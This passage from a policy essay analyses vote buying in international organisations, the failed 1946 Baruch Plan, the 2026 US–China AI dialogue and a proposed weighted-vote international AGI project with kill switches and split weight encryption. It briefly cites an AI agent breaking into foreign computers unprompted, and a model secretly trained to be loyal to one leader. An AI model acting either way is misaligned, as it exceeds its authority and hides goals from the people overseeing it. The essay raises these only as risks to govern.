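*Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations* (Dippel 2015) and *Foreign Aid and Voting Behavior in an International Organization* (Strand and Tuman 2012) tested the accusation against Japan statistically. Both found a link between Japanese aid and support for Japan in the commission.

A link between Japanese aid and pro-whaling votes does not prove that Japan bought the votes. Japan may give more to governments that already agree with it, and an island that depends on fishing has its own reasons both to want a new harbour and to oppose limits on hunting at sea. Comparing the same country before and after it changes sides removes the effect of being an island. But if a new government is friendlier to Japan in general, its votes and the aid it receives may both change without any deal.

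The UN Security Council provides a cleaner test of vote buying, because ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected immediately. A country's value to a vote buyer therefore rises and falls on a fixed schedule. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid countries received as members with the aid they received at other times. American aid rose by 59% during membership and UN aid by 8%. For a typical developing country, that was about $16 million more a year from the United States and $1 million more from the UN.

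They also measured how prominent the Council was each year by counting New York Times articles about it. In the years when it was most prominent, American aid to a member rose by about $45 million. Aid returned to its earlier level soon after a country left the Council, which is hard to explain by lasting friendship or growing need. The increase in UN aid came mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has had great influence.

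Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) also found that temporary members of the UN Security Council received more World Bank projects, although the loans were not larger. None of these findings shows that the money changed a vote. Some countries may have received aid for votes they would have cast anyway, and a seat on the Council also gives a government more chances to ask for help.

### Defences and what they cost

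Secret ballots prevent a vote buyer from checking whether a government kept its promise. In 1996 Australia lost a secret election for a Security Council seat when fewer countries voted for it than had promised to. A secret vote at the IMO would have let a Caribbean government promise Washington to vote one way and then vote another.

But secrecy also keeps parliaments and voters from learning how their government voted, and it removes the record that helps other members tell a saboteur from an honest rival. A buyer can still reward or punish countries according to the overall result. Japan itself proposed secret ballots in the whaling commission, saying they would protect small countries from pressure by environmental groups, and lost by 33 votes to 30 in 2006. A country that relied mainly on bought votes would have had reason to prefer open ballots, so the proposal is weak evidence in Japan's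 favour.

With a higher quota, a state must win over more countries to pass a new decision but fewer to block one. The three-quarters rule kept the suspension of whaling in place when Japan's side had a majority of one. At the IMO, a high quota helped the United States, which wanted to block the framework. If the 79 countries that voted yes or no in April 2025 had all voted on adoption, the United States could have defeated the framework by turning 11 yes votes into noes. Under a simple majority, it would have needed 24. ENGINE's *Support builds for IMO framework amid US pressure* (2025) put the number under the actual rule at 15, assuming that 64 of the countries entitled to vote took part.

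The quota limits in the five-country model assume a fixed number of saboteurs, but threats and money can add more before each vote. Founders can at least close the procedural gap that Saudi Arabia used. If postponing a decision for a year had also required a two-thirds majority, the motion would have needed 71 votes and failed. This rule would make it harder for a majority with honest doubts to get more time, so a reasonable exception would be to let a simple majority approve a short delay, perhaps of a month.

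**Limits on new members' votes** would target recruitment. A body could make countries wait two or three years before they vote, or restrict votes on catches to countries with a whaling industry or a coast. A waiting period would hardly have stopped Japan, whose campaign lasted for many years, and it would also have delayed the votes of recruits who helped suspend whaling. A coastline test would exclude Mongolia, which voted with Japan, but also Switzerland and Austria, which opposed it. Neither rule would have helped at the IMO, where the United States put pressure on existing members. An AI treaty would also appeal less to poorer countries if they had to follow its rules for years before voting on them.

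**Disclosure of aid** is the easiest defence to adopt. Rich countries already publish most of their aid, which let economists study it, and a joint body could require members to report grants to one another in the months around a vote. The whaling commission took a related step in 2011 when it required countries to pay their fees from government bank accounts, after reports that others had paid for some members. Disclosure may cast suspicion on ordinary aid, and a donor can move the money to a less visible channel. It also does nothing about threats that a state makes publicly.

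Supporters of a decision probably need to share the harm from retaliation if they are to withstand open threats. A 2023 EU law lets the bloc answer economic coercion with tariffs and other restrictions, but it doesn't protect countries outside the EU, such as the Bahamas. The partners in a joint AI project could make a broader promise. If the country that supplies the chips threatened to cut off a small member over its vote, the others would give that member some of their own computing time. They would need to set this time aside in advance, because a small government may have to vote the day after it is threatened.

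## The Baruch Plan and the US–China talks: two powers with opposed interests

When a scheme needs two particular powers and either can ruin it by staying out, a majority can't outvote the holdout and a powerful state can't frighten it into changing its vote, as they could with a small country. A limit on atomic bombs in 1946 would have been worthless unless both the United States and the Soviet Union observed it, and a limit on advanced AI would now achieve little without both the United States and China. Money is also less useful than it was between A and B in the five-country model, because there may be no sum large enough to persuade a government to put itself at its rival's mercy.

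### The American plan of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission with twelve members: the eleven countries then on the Security Council, and Canada. Only the United States had atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union was developing its own. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the negotiations for lessons that apply to AI and similar technologies.

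The American proposal began as a report by consultants, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for a government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police national atomic programmes, since the same materials can fuel a power station or a bomb. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own all the uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. This would also have made cheating easier to recognise, because any national uranium mine would have been a violation, whatever its purpose.

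The consultants also planned for the scheme's collapse. The authority would spread its reactors and laboratories among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would be far ahead if governments seized whatever was on their soil. But they wrongly believed that the authority could treat nuclear fuel so that nobody could make bombs from it.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, wanted penalties. On 14 June 1946 he presented a tougher version of the plan, telling the other members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, for the Carnegie Endowment). His version would have given private companies a larger role in mining, abolished the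 Security Council veto on atomic matters, and required a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a plan that reversed the order of the steps.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Soviet Union reveals its atomic resources | Governments ban atomic bombs and destroy them within three months |
| Later steps | The authority takes over dangerous activities, and the United States finally gives up its bombs | UN committees exchange scientific information and check that states comply |
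| Punishment | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| Veto | None on atomic matters | The Security Council veto remains |
| If the scheme collapses early | The United States has its bombs and knows about Soviet resources | The United States has no bombs, and the Soviet Union may still have a secret programme |

### Why abolishing the veto could not settle it

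Zaidi and Dafoe describe the order of steps in the American plan as a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would have given up little in the early stages, so it could have abandoned the plan halfway and lost almost nothing. By then the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets that it could not take back. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, could also have used a list of Soviet mines and plants to choose targets.

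Gromyko's proposed sequence would have put the United States in the same position. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union had stopped trying to build one, and Soviet courts would have dealt with any Soviet violation. Each government had good reason to reject the other's plan, even if it thought the other was probably honest.

Baruch objected mainly to the veto, arguing that a violator could use it to block its own punishment. Russia's later protection of Syria in the Security Council shows that this danger is real. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value. If the plan had broken down, the only real sanction would have been a threat of war, which the United States could have made without winning a vote.

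If the Soviet Union had given up the veto but Baruch had kept his order of steps, the Soviets would still have had to open themselves to inspection first, and they would also have been subject to a commission in which most members sided with the United States. If Baruch had accepted the veto instead, the United States would still have kept its bombs until the last step. The voting rule determined who could order a punishment, but both governments feared what could happen before any vote.

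In late December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. That 83% majority was enough to pass even under a four-fifths rule, but the plan still failed. The abstentions amounted to a veto because the proposed authority was supposed to own the world's uranium and could not do its job without the Soviet Union's.

The United States and the Soviet Union continued their atomic programmes throughout the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of atomic and hydrogen bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. In 1957, governments founded the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) describes the agency as a source of "partial measures" against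 the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Whether either side was sincere

Historians disagree about what Baruch wanted. Shane Maddock has argued that Baruch may have designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest less sinister motives, saying he may have disliked being a messenger for Acheson and Lilienthal, wanted to limit the damage if the Soviet Union cheated, and hoped to keep part of the industry in private hands. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan an "early, serious attempt" at control. But Congress published the study while the United States was preparing for a new round of arms talks and had reason to present its record favourably.

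By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government as a whole had lost any hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet Union wanted to embarrass the United States and learn about its bomb programme, and historians believe it never expected anyone to accept Gromyko's plan. The evidence on the Soviet side is thinner, because historians have written less about it.

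People within each government also had different aims. The consultants who drafted the original report seem to have believed its plan would work. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, was a hawk until late 1945, when he adopted a cooperative plan after finding that the bomb gave him no advantage in negotiations with the Soviet Union. A foreign government could have found both sincere and cynical Americans on the same delegation.

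If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, the US and Soviet governments were both acting in bad faith by the summer of 1946, publicly seeking an agreement they no longer wanted. But the usual remedies for a saboteur would not have worked. Excluding either country would have made the plan pointless, and honesty alone would not have saved it, because two sincere governments would still have argued over who had to make itself vulnerable first.

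*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have taken from nuclear history, reports a similar conclusion by Boudreaux and colleagues. They argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that a country proposing such a plan for AI cannot expect its rivals to see it as fair.

### What the United States and China want from AI talks

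American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. A follow-up meeting in Switzerland the next year went badly. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American limits on chip exports (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". In November 2024, the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

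The two governments have since changed their language. By the Security Council debate of September 2026, China was calling for restrictions and the United States opposed global governance. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that President Trump had also asked American companies not to slow down, in order to stay ahead of China. Xi Jinping told him that AI must always remain under human control.

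Their interests have changed less. The United States leads in AI and doesn't want an agreement that would end its lead. China wants the United States to lift its restrictions on chips, and it doesn't want an agreement that would keep it in second place. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He thought the modest results of the September summit might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

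The two countries could easily repeat the dispute of 1946. An inspection scheme for AI would probably start with a count of data centres and advanced chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reported these estimates after the United States tightened its rules on both sources. American officials would learn from an honest Chinese declaration what to cut off next. China could ask the United States to lift its chip controls before the count, but if the United States agreed, it would give up its main advantage before it knew what China had.

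The comparison has limits. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI, whereas governments controlled early atomic energy. They also expect AI to be harder to verify, and they see no obvious point where more AI stops being useful. Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, more bombs add little, but a country with strong AI may still fear a rival with slightly better AI. But today's great powers know more about each other than the Americans and Soviets did, and their relations are less zero-sum.

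### What they agreed in 2026

Alarm over Mythos, a model that can break into computer systems, made by the American company Anthropic, helped revive the talks in May 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported. In September, American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warnings about AI incidents.

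*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the slightly different accounts that the two governments published. The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises another exchange "by November 2026". China's text refers to AI and says "in November". The difference in names has mattered little so far. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. But if anyone took the American term literally, a channel for superintelligence would cover fewer incidents than one for AI.

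Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The governments did not include this in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the summit of Pacific economies there, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

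| Subject | What they agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Whether either country will change anything as a result |
| Incident channel | To set up a way of warning each other | What counts as an incident, who runs the channel and what follows a warning |
| Military decisions | To keep humans involved | Which decisions this covers, how much involvement is enough and how anyone would check |

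Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such a comparison would be useful, but he was describing a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the incident channel. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance with the military understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

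United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had set the next exchange for 27 November. No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by the end of the month, so it is unclear whether it took place. A short delay would mean little, since trade officials run the dialogue and had several other disputes to handle. No meeting by the spring and no new date would be much stronger evidence that one of the governments has lost interest.

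### Narrow agreements on shared dangers

An incident channel is a sensible place for rivals to start, because neither has to give up an advantage. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers without being told to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. In both cases, the country where the incident began benefits from giving a quick warning, because the other might otherwise mistake the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

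A dishonest member can do only limited damage through such a channel. It can hide an incident or call a deliberate attack an accident, but it could do both without the channel. An honest government may also hesitate to send warnings, since they can reveal how capable its systems are or where its security is weak. Triolo therefore thought the channel would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. He also said each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it can't warn others about incidents it doesn't know about.

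The two countries could also adopt parallel rules at home. Gilad Abiri (2026), in an essay for the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each government could enforce such rules on its own companies without letting foreign inspectors in. Neither could be sure that the other was enforcing them strictly, but each would still benefit from a test that prevented a dangerous accident at home.

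The United States and the Soviet Union used a similar approach in 1963. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and, with the United Kingdom, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which harmed everybody, but the arms race continued with underground tests. Narrow agreements often have this weakness, since governments can agree on them partly because they leave the main rivalry alone.

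### Taking turns

Rivals can cooperate more if they break a large exchange into small steps. Suppose each of two powers can make a concession that it values at 12 and the other values at 15. If both follow through, each gains 3. But if A gives up everything first, B can keep its own concession and gain 15, while A loses 12.

Now suppose they make the exchange in twelve rounds, each giving up 1 and receiving 1.25 every time. If A stops as soon as B cheats, A loses only 1. B also has more reason to be honest, because cheating saves it 1 but loses it a gain of 0.25 in every later round. If at least five rounds remain after the current one, B does better by continuing, provided it trusts A to do the same.

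Near the last round, each side can again gain more by cheating than by cooperating. Both sides can foresee this, so they may distrust each other in earlier rounds too. One remedy is a benefit that continues after the last round but stops if either side cheats. For two AI powers, this could be access to each other's markets or to shared warnings about dangerous systems.

The method works best with reversible steps. A country can restart a paused training run if its rival doesn't pause too, but it can't take back a trade secret or the location of a data centre once it has disclosed them. Baruch's plan began with an irreversible disclosure. Vannevar Bush, a senior science official, had suggested a more gradual order in November 1945. The United States would have started by sharing basic science, and both sides would then have gradually exchanged information about materials and plants, leaving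 the American bombs until last. The Soviet Union might still have refused, but it would have received basic science before it had to reveal anything.

China and the United States already take turns making concessions in trade. On 24 November 2026, China extended its pause on export restrictions for gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment, even though the United States had just introduced rules against remote access to advanced chips. China said those rules violated an understanding between the two presidents. A Chinese government researcher told The Straits Times that China was being patient and still had "many options". An expiry date can be useful between two rivals, because each can respond to cheating by letting its own concession lapse. In the EU, by contrast, regular renewals of sanctions gave Hungary repeated chances to demand concessions.

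### A bargain that lasted three decades

The arms talks of the 1970s did little to reduce nuclear arsenals but led to more ambitious treaties, according to *Cold War to Code War* by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. One was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads.

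By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union accepted the larger cut because both sides would end with none of these missiles, and because the American ones in Europe could reach its territory within minutes. Each country sent inspectors to the other's bases to watch the destruction, and some stayed for years outside a missile factory. Neither government had to disarm first and hope that the other would follow.

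The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of fruitless talks. Since 2014, the United States had accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this and claimed that American missile defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. Inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Even if they had continued, inspectors might not have found the missile, because they could visit only agreed sites.

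American officials had also complained that China was free to build the missiles that the treaty denied to the United States. An agreement between two powers becomes less attractive to them when a third country grows strong outside it. Russia and several American allies have far less advanced AI than the United States and China, but a strict agreement between those two would eventually have to cover any country that came close to catching up.

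### Payments and reserved matters

Linking AI to other subjects can help rivals too. The September summit produced an arrangement to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, along with the dialogue on AI. The United States could also offer China more advanced chips, but this would strengthen the capability it is worried about. The offer may also be losing its value, since China has ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States allows it to buy. Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. Tariff cuts and farm purchases are safer concessions because they do little to change who leads in AI.

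But using trade concessions to win agreement on AI also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the same officials are responsible for both subjects. The two governments should at least promise to keep the incident channel open if the truce fails, since they are more likely to misread an accident when relations are bad.

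If both powers join a larger AI scheme, the founders can protect them with *reserved matters*, subjects on which no vote can bind a member without its consent. The use of military systems and the handover of the files that make up a company's most advanced models are obvious candidates, because each power would probably leave rather than let a majority decide either. The scheme could decide other subjects, such as common testing standards or the budget, by an ordinary supermajority.

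Founders should separate decisions about punishment from decisions about facts. In 1946, the United States could have let the Soviet Union keep its veto over punishment in exchange for inspectors who could publish their findings without anyone's permission. If the veto was as worthless as Zaidi and Dafoe think, the United States would have given up little. This trade would not have settled which side had to open its plants first, so the negotiators would still have needed a fairer order of steps.

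If member states reserve too many matters for themselves, a joint scheme can be left with little to decide. Governments excluded military AI from the remit of the UN's scientific panel, which made the panel easier to accept but prevented it from studying some of the systems that the United States and China fear most in each other's hands. A narrower exclusion would let each power refuse any limit on its military systems but still require it to report an accident that spreads beyond its borders.

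## A joint AGI project with weighted votes: the Intelsat model

Reserved matters protect a powerful state from the majority. Countries that build an AI system with the United States may instead need protection from the United States, which could hold a majority of the votes by itself.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project to develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, at any level of expertise and more cheaply. The United States would own 52% of the project and decide most questions alone, but would need its partners' agreement on the most important ones. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It is unfinished, and its author expects many of the details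 to be wrong, but it is concrete enough to test against a member that acts in bad faith.

### How Intelsat divided its votes

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. The American government wanted a quick success and a network that would also reach poor countries, but AT&T, the country's dominant telephone company, was planning a network that would mainly serve rich ones. So in 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms.

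Governments signed the interim agreement in August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the investment. Negotiators based these shares on estimates of international telephone traffic. The United States started with 61%, the United Kingdom with 8.4%, and France and West Germany with 6.1% each. Fifteen smaller members shared the rest.

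Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, probably a transposition of 61.0%. The difference matters because newcomers could receive up to 17% of the votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion. That would leave the United States with at least 50.6% if it started from 61%, but it could have lost its majority if it started from 60.1%.

Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could make them alone once enough members were present. Decisions on fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, required the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. The European members held 30.5 points and could block these decisions by voting together, since Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them.

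But for some decisions needed to build the first global system, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. The United States could then go ahead with the votes of just Canada, Australia and Japan, which it had insisted on including as a counterweight to Europe. A united Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

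### The override of 1971

The allies accepted American dominance partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. The permanent rules are in the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), which opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. It tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites. On the Board of Governors, which ran the system, votes were based on each member's use of the public telephone and broadcasting services, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the total vote. The other governors split any excess equally.

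The governors had to seek unanimity. If they failed, they could still pass a substantive decision in either of two ways:

- At least four governors with two thirds of the votes agreed.
- All the governors except three agreed, however few votes they had.

On a board of 20, 17 governors could therefore overrule a member with 40% of the votes. That member needed at least three others to block a decision. This gave the largest user strong influence but no veto of its own.

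All member states also met in an Assembly of Parties, where each had one vote and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. A treaty amendment approved by the Assembly took effect if two thirds of the states accepted it and those states together held two thirds of the investment. Acceptance by 85% of the states was also enough, whatever their investment. An amendment bound every remaining member, so the other states could have changed the treaty over American objections, though the United States could have left on three months' notice.

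The American share kept falling, to about a quarter in the 1980s, as other countries used the system more. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business.

### The proposal for AGI

Forethought proposes nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea have companies that are essential for making advanced chips. Taiwan makes the majority of the most advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Intelsat's history gives this some support, since China joined in 1977, the year after Taiwan's government left.

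| Owner | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later members and private investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Not specified |

The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought wants a large lead over competitors so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments. Members would agree not to train frontier models for AI research outside the project. Under the draft treaty, a member would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ computing operations and would have to accept checks that the model can't automate much of AI research.

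Countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, weighted by equity. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes:

- choosing the company that develops AGI,
- setting limits on the AI's goals, for example to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person,
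- deploying a model or releasing its *weights*, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy,
- excluding a country that wants to join, and judging whether a non-member is in good standing,
- enforcing the project's agreements and amending the treaty.

However, the draft treaty leaves out the requirement for six founders to agree.

Two physical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would take six founders.

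Countries outside the project would be in *good standing* if they verifiably refrained from training frontier models without permission and did not attack members. They would receive some of the project's equity, cheap but restricted access to its AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with members.

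The treaty would be temporary, like the 1964 Intelsat agreement. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### Who can decide and who can block

With 52% of the equity, the United States can pass or block any ordinary decision by itself. It can also block any major decision, because the other members hold only 48% of the votes even if all the equity carries votes.

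Whether the United States needs anyone else's votes to reach a two-thirds majority depends on how much of the equity has voting rights. Companies' shares would not have them, and Forethought doesn't specify whether the 10% for countries in good standing would.

| Equity that carries votes | Total points | American share of votes | Further points the United States needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
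| All of it | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23% for later buyers | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If all the equity carries votes, the United States and the eight other founders together hold 67% of the votes, barely enough for a major decision. But if 78% or less of the equity carries votes, the United States holds two thirds of the votes by itself. This would be true on the project's first day if unsold shares don't count, and could stay true if companies bought most of the 23%. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then deploy a model, change the limits on its goals or amend the treaty without any partner's support.

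Requiring six founders to agree would prevent this. The United States would need five partners, and any four founders could block a major decision, even with less than 10% of the equity between them. By the test from the five-country model, a six-of-nine rule withstands two saboteurs, unless one of them is the United States. The founders should therefore restore this requirement in the treaty and include companies' shares in the total used to calculate two thirds.

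Intelsat's permanent rules would have limited the United States much more. With its vote capped at 40%, the United States could not have made even ordinary decisions alone. If the board had included only the nine founders, any six of the other governors could have overruled the United States, and all eight could have amended the treaty without it. Forethought's plan is much closer to the interim agreement than to the permanent one.

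### If a small member leaks or obstructs

One of the smaller founders, with about 2% of the equity, could do little by voting if it wanted the project to fail, because the United States decides ordinary matters and a founder needs three others to block a major decision.

The kill switches could give a saboteur more power. If each founder can shut down the data centres alone, each of the nine governments has a veto over keeping the system running. If several founders have to act together, a lone saboteur can't stop the project, but a founder that discovers a real emergency must first convince others. A reasonable compromise would let any founder stop the system for a few days and require four founders to extend the pause. Four founders can already block a new deployment, so this wouldn't give any group much more power.

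Leaks are a greater danger than votes. Cryptographers can split a key into nine pieces so that any six unlock a file and five reveal nothing about it. A disloyal founder would then learn nothing from its own piece. But computers normally need unencrypted weights to run a model, so a government that hosts a data centre might be able to copy them. Some chips can protect data while processing it, but the other founders would have to trust the chips' designers, most of whom are American. Encryption also doesn't stop an engineer from telling a foreign government how the project trained its model.

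Forethought's draft treaty contains no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. The founders could treat suspension as enforcement and approve it as a major decision, but the offending member could dispute their power to do so. Without such a procedure, they would have to rely on the general law of treaties, which requires every party not in breach to agree on a collective response.

Intelsat had clearer rules. If the agency or company that represented a country broke its obligations and did not fix the problem within three months of a warning, the board could suspend its rights. The members, with one vote each, could then remove it by a two-thirds vote. A member whose payment was three months overdue lost its rights automatically.

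Three months would be far too long if someone were copying the weights. An AGI project should cut off a suspected member's access immediately and give it a hearing within days. It should expel a member only for a deliberate leak, because hackers might have stolen the weights from an honest member. Expulsion would not recover leaked weights, so limiting how many people and data centres have access would probably do more good than any penalty.

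A small member may also obstruct the project because a decision would really harm it, for instance if a deployment would destroy an industry that employs many of its people. The project could use its profits to compensate that member. The Netherlands could get a hearing even without votes, because its company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. New Zealand has no comparable leverage and would depend more on the rules.

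### If the majority holder acts in bad faith

Suppose the American government joins to get its partners' money, researchers and chips, but plans to take sole control once AGI exists. With a majority of the votes, it could legally appoint loyal managers, assign its own security officers to the most sensitive work, and favour research with military uses. The partners' vote on the AI's goals would be of limited use if the company training the model secretly built in loyalty to the American president. The partners would need their own experts inside the company, with access to the training data and the finished model.

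The United States could also avoid the two-thirds rule by claiming that a decision is not a major one. The draft treaty makes "when to deploy a model" a major decision but doesn't define deployment. American officials might argue that using the model inside the project to design its successor is ordinary research. If the board settled such disputes by simple majority, the United States would judge its own case. At Intelsat, the chairman decided whether a question was substantive, and two thirds of the governors, each with one vote, could overrule him. An AGI treaty should include a similar rule and treat risky internal use as deployment.

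Finally, the United States could seize the project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to develop AI far beyond human ability might quickly automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. The author calls this speculative. But if it is even roughly right, the partners would have to stop a seizure within days, and a vote to suspend the United States afterwards would achieve nothing.

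The encrypted weights and kill switches could slow a seizure. American soldiers could occupy the data centres in the United States, but the government could not unlock stored copies of the weights without five other founders. The partners could also shut down the computers abroad, and those in the United States if American engineers had not disabled the switches. The government could still copy the weights from a running system or order the American companies to train a new model. The safeguards would therefore probably give the partners some time, perhaps months if the project had to repeat a long training run.

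That time is useful only if the partners still have something to withhold. ASML's machines need regular servicing, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips require. The partners would lose this leverage if they delivered years' worth of equipment at the start, so they should deliver it in instalments, just as two rivals can make cheating less attractive by cooperating in small steps. This could deter a government that expects only a commercial advantage, though it might not deter one that expects to dominate the world.

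### The case for accepting American predominance

The core idea in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions. The United States would probably refuse a project that it didn't control, and its allies gain from even a limited say if the alternative is the United States developing AGI alone. Forethought also expects an American majority to make decisions faster. A UN-led project would be more legitimate, but deadlock in the Security Council could stop it.

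In return, the United States' partners would pay part of the cost. Forethought estimates that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, whereas Intelsat's founders planned to spend $200 million. American companies would also have a more secure supply of chips and could recruit researchers who might not want to help one country dominate the world.

**Weak protection for partners** is the most serious objection. Forethought answers that partners would be even worse off if the United States acted alone. That is reasonable but incomplete, because partners that joined would give up their own frontier AI programmes and perhaps their freedom to choose who buys their chip-making equipment. A country could therefore end up weaker than if it had stayed out. Forethought suggests that the other founders form a coalition before they approach Washington,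 as the Europeans did in the 1960s. They could then insist on the six-founder rule and a cap on American votes.

The promise of a later renegotiation would also help the partners less than it did at Intelsat. In 1964 Europe was expected to catch up in satellite technology, so its governments could wait for better terms. With AGI, the leader may become harder to challenge each year, so a renegotiation up to five years after AGI could come when the partners have nothing left to bargain with. It would be better to agree on the permanent rules before the project trains a system that could make the partners unnecessary.

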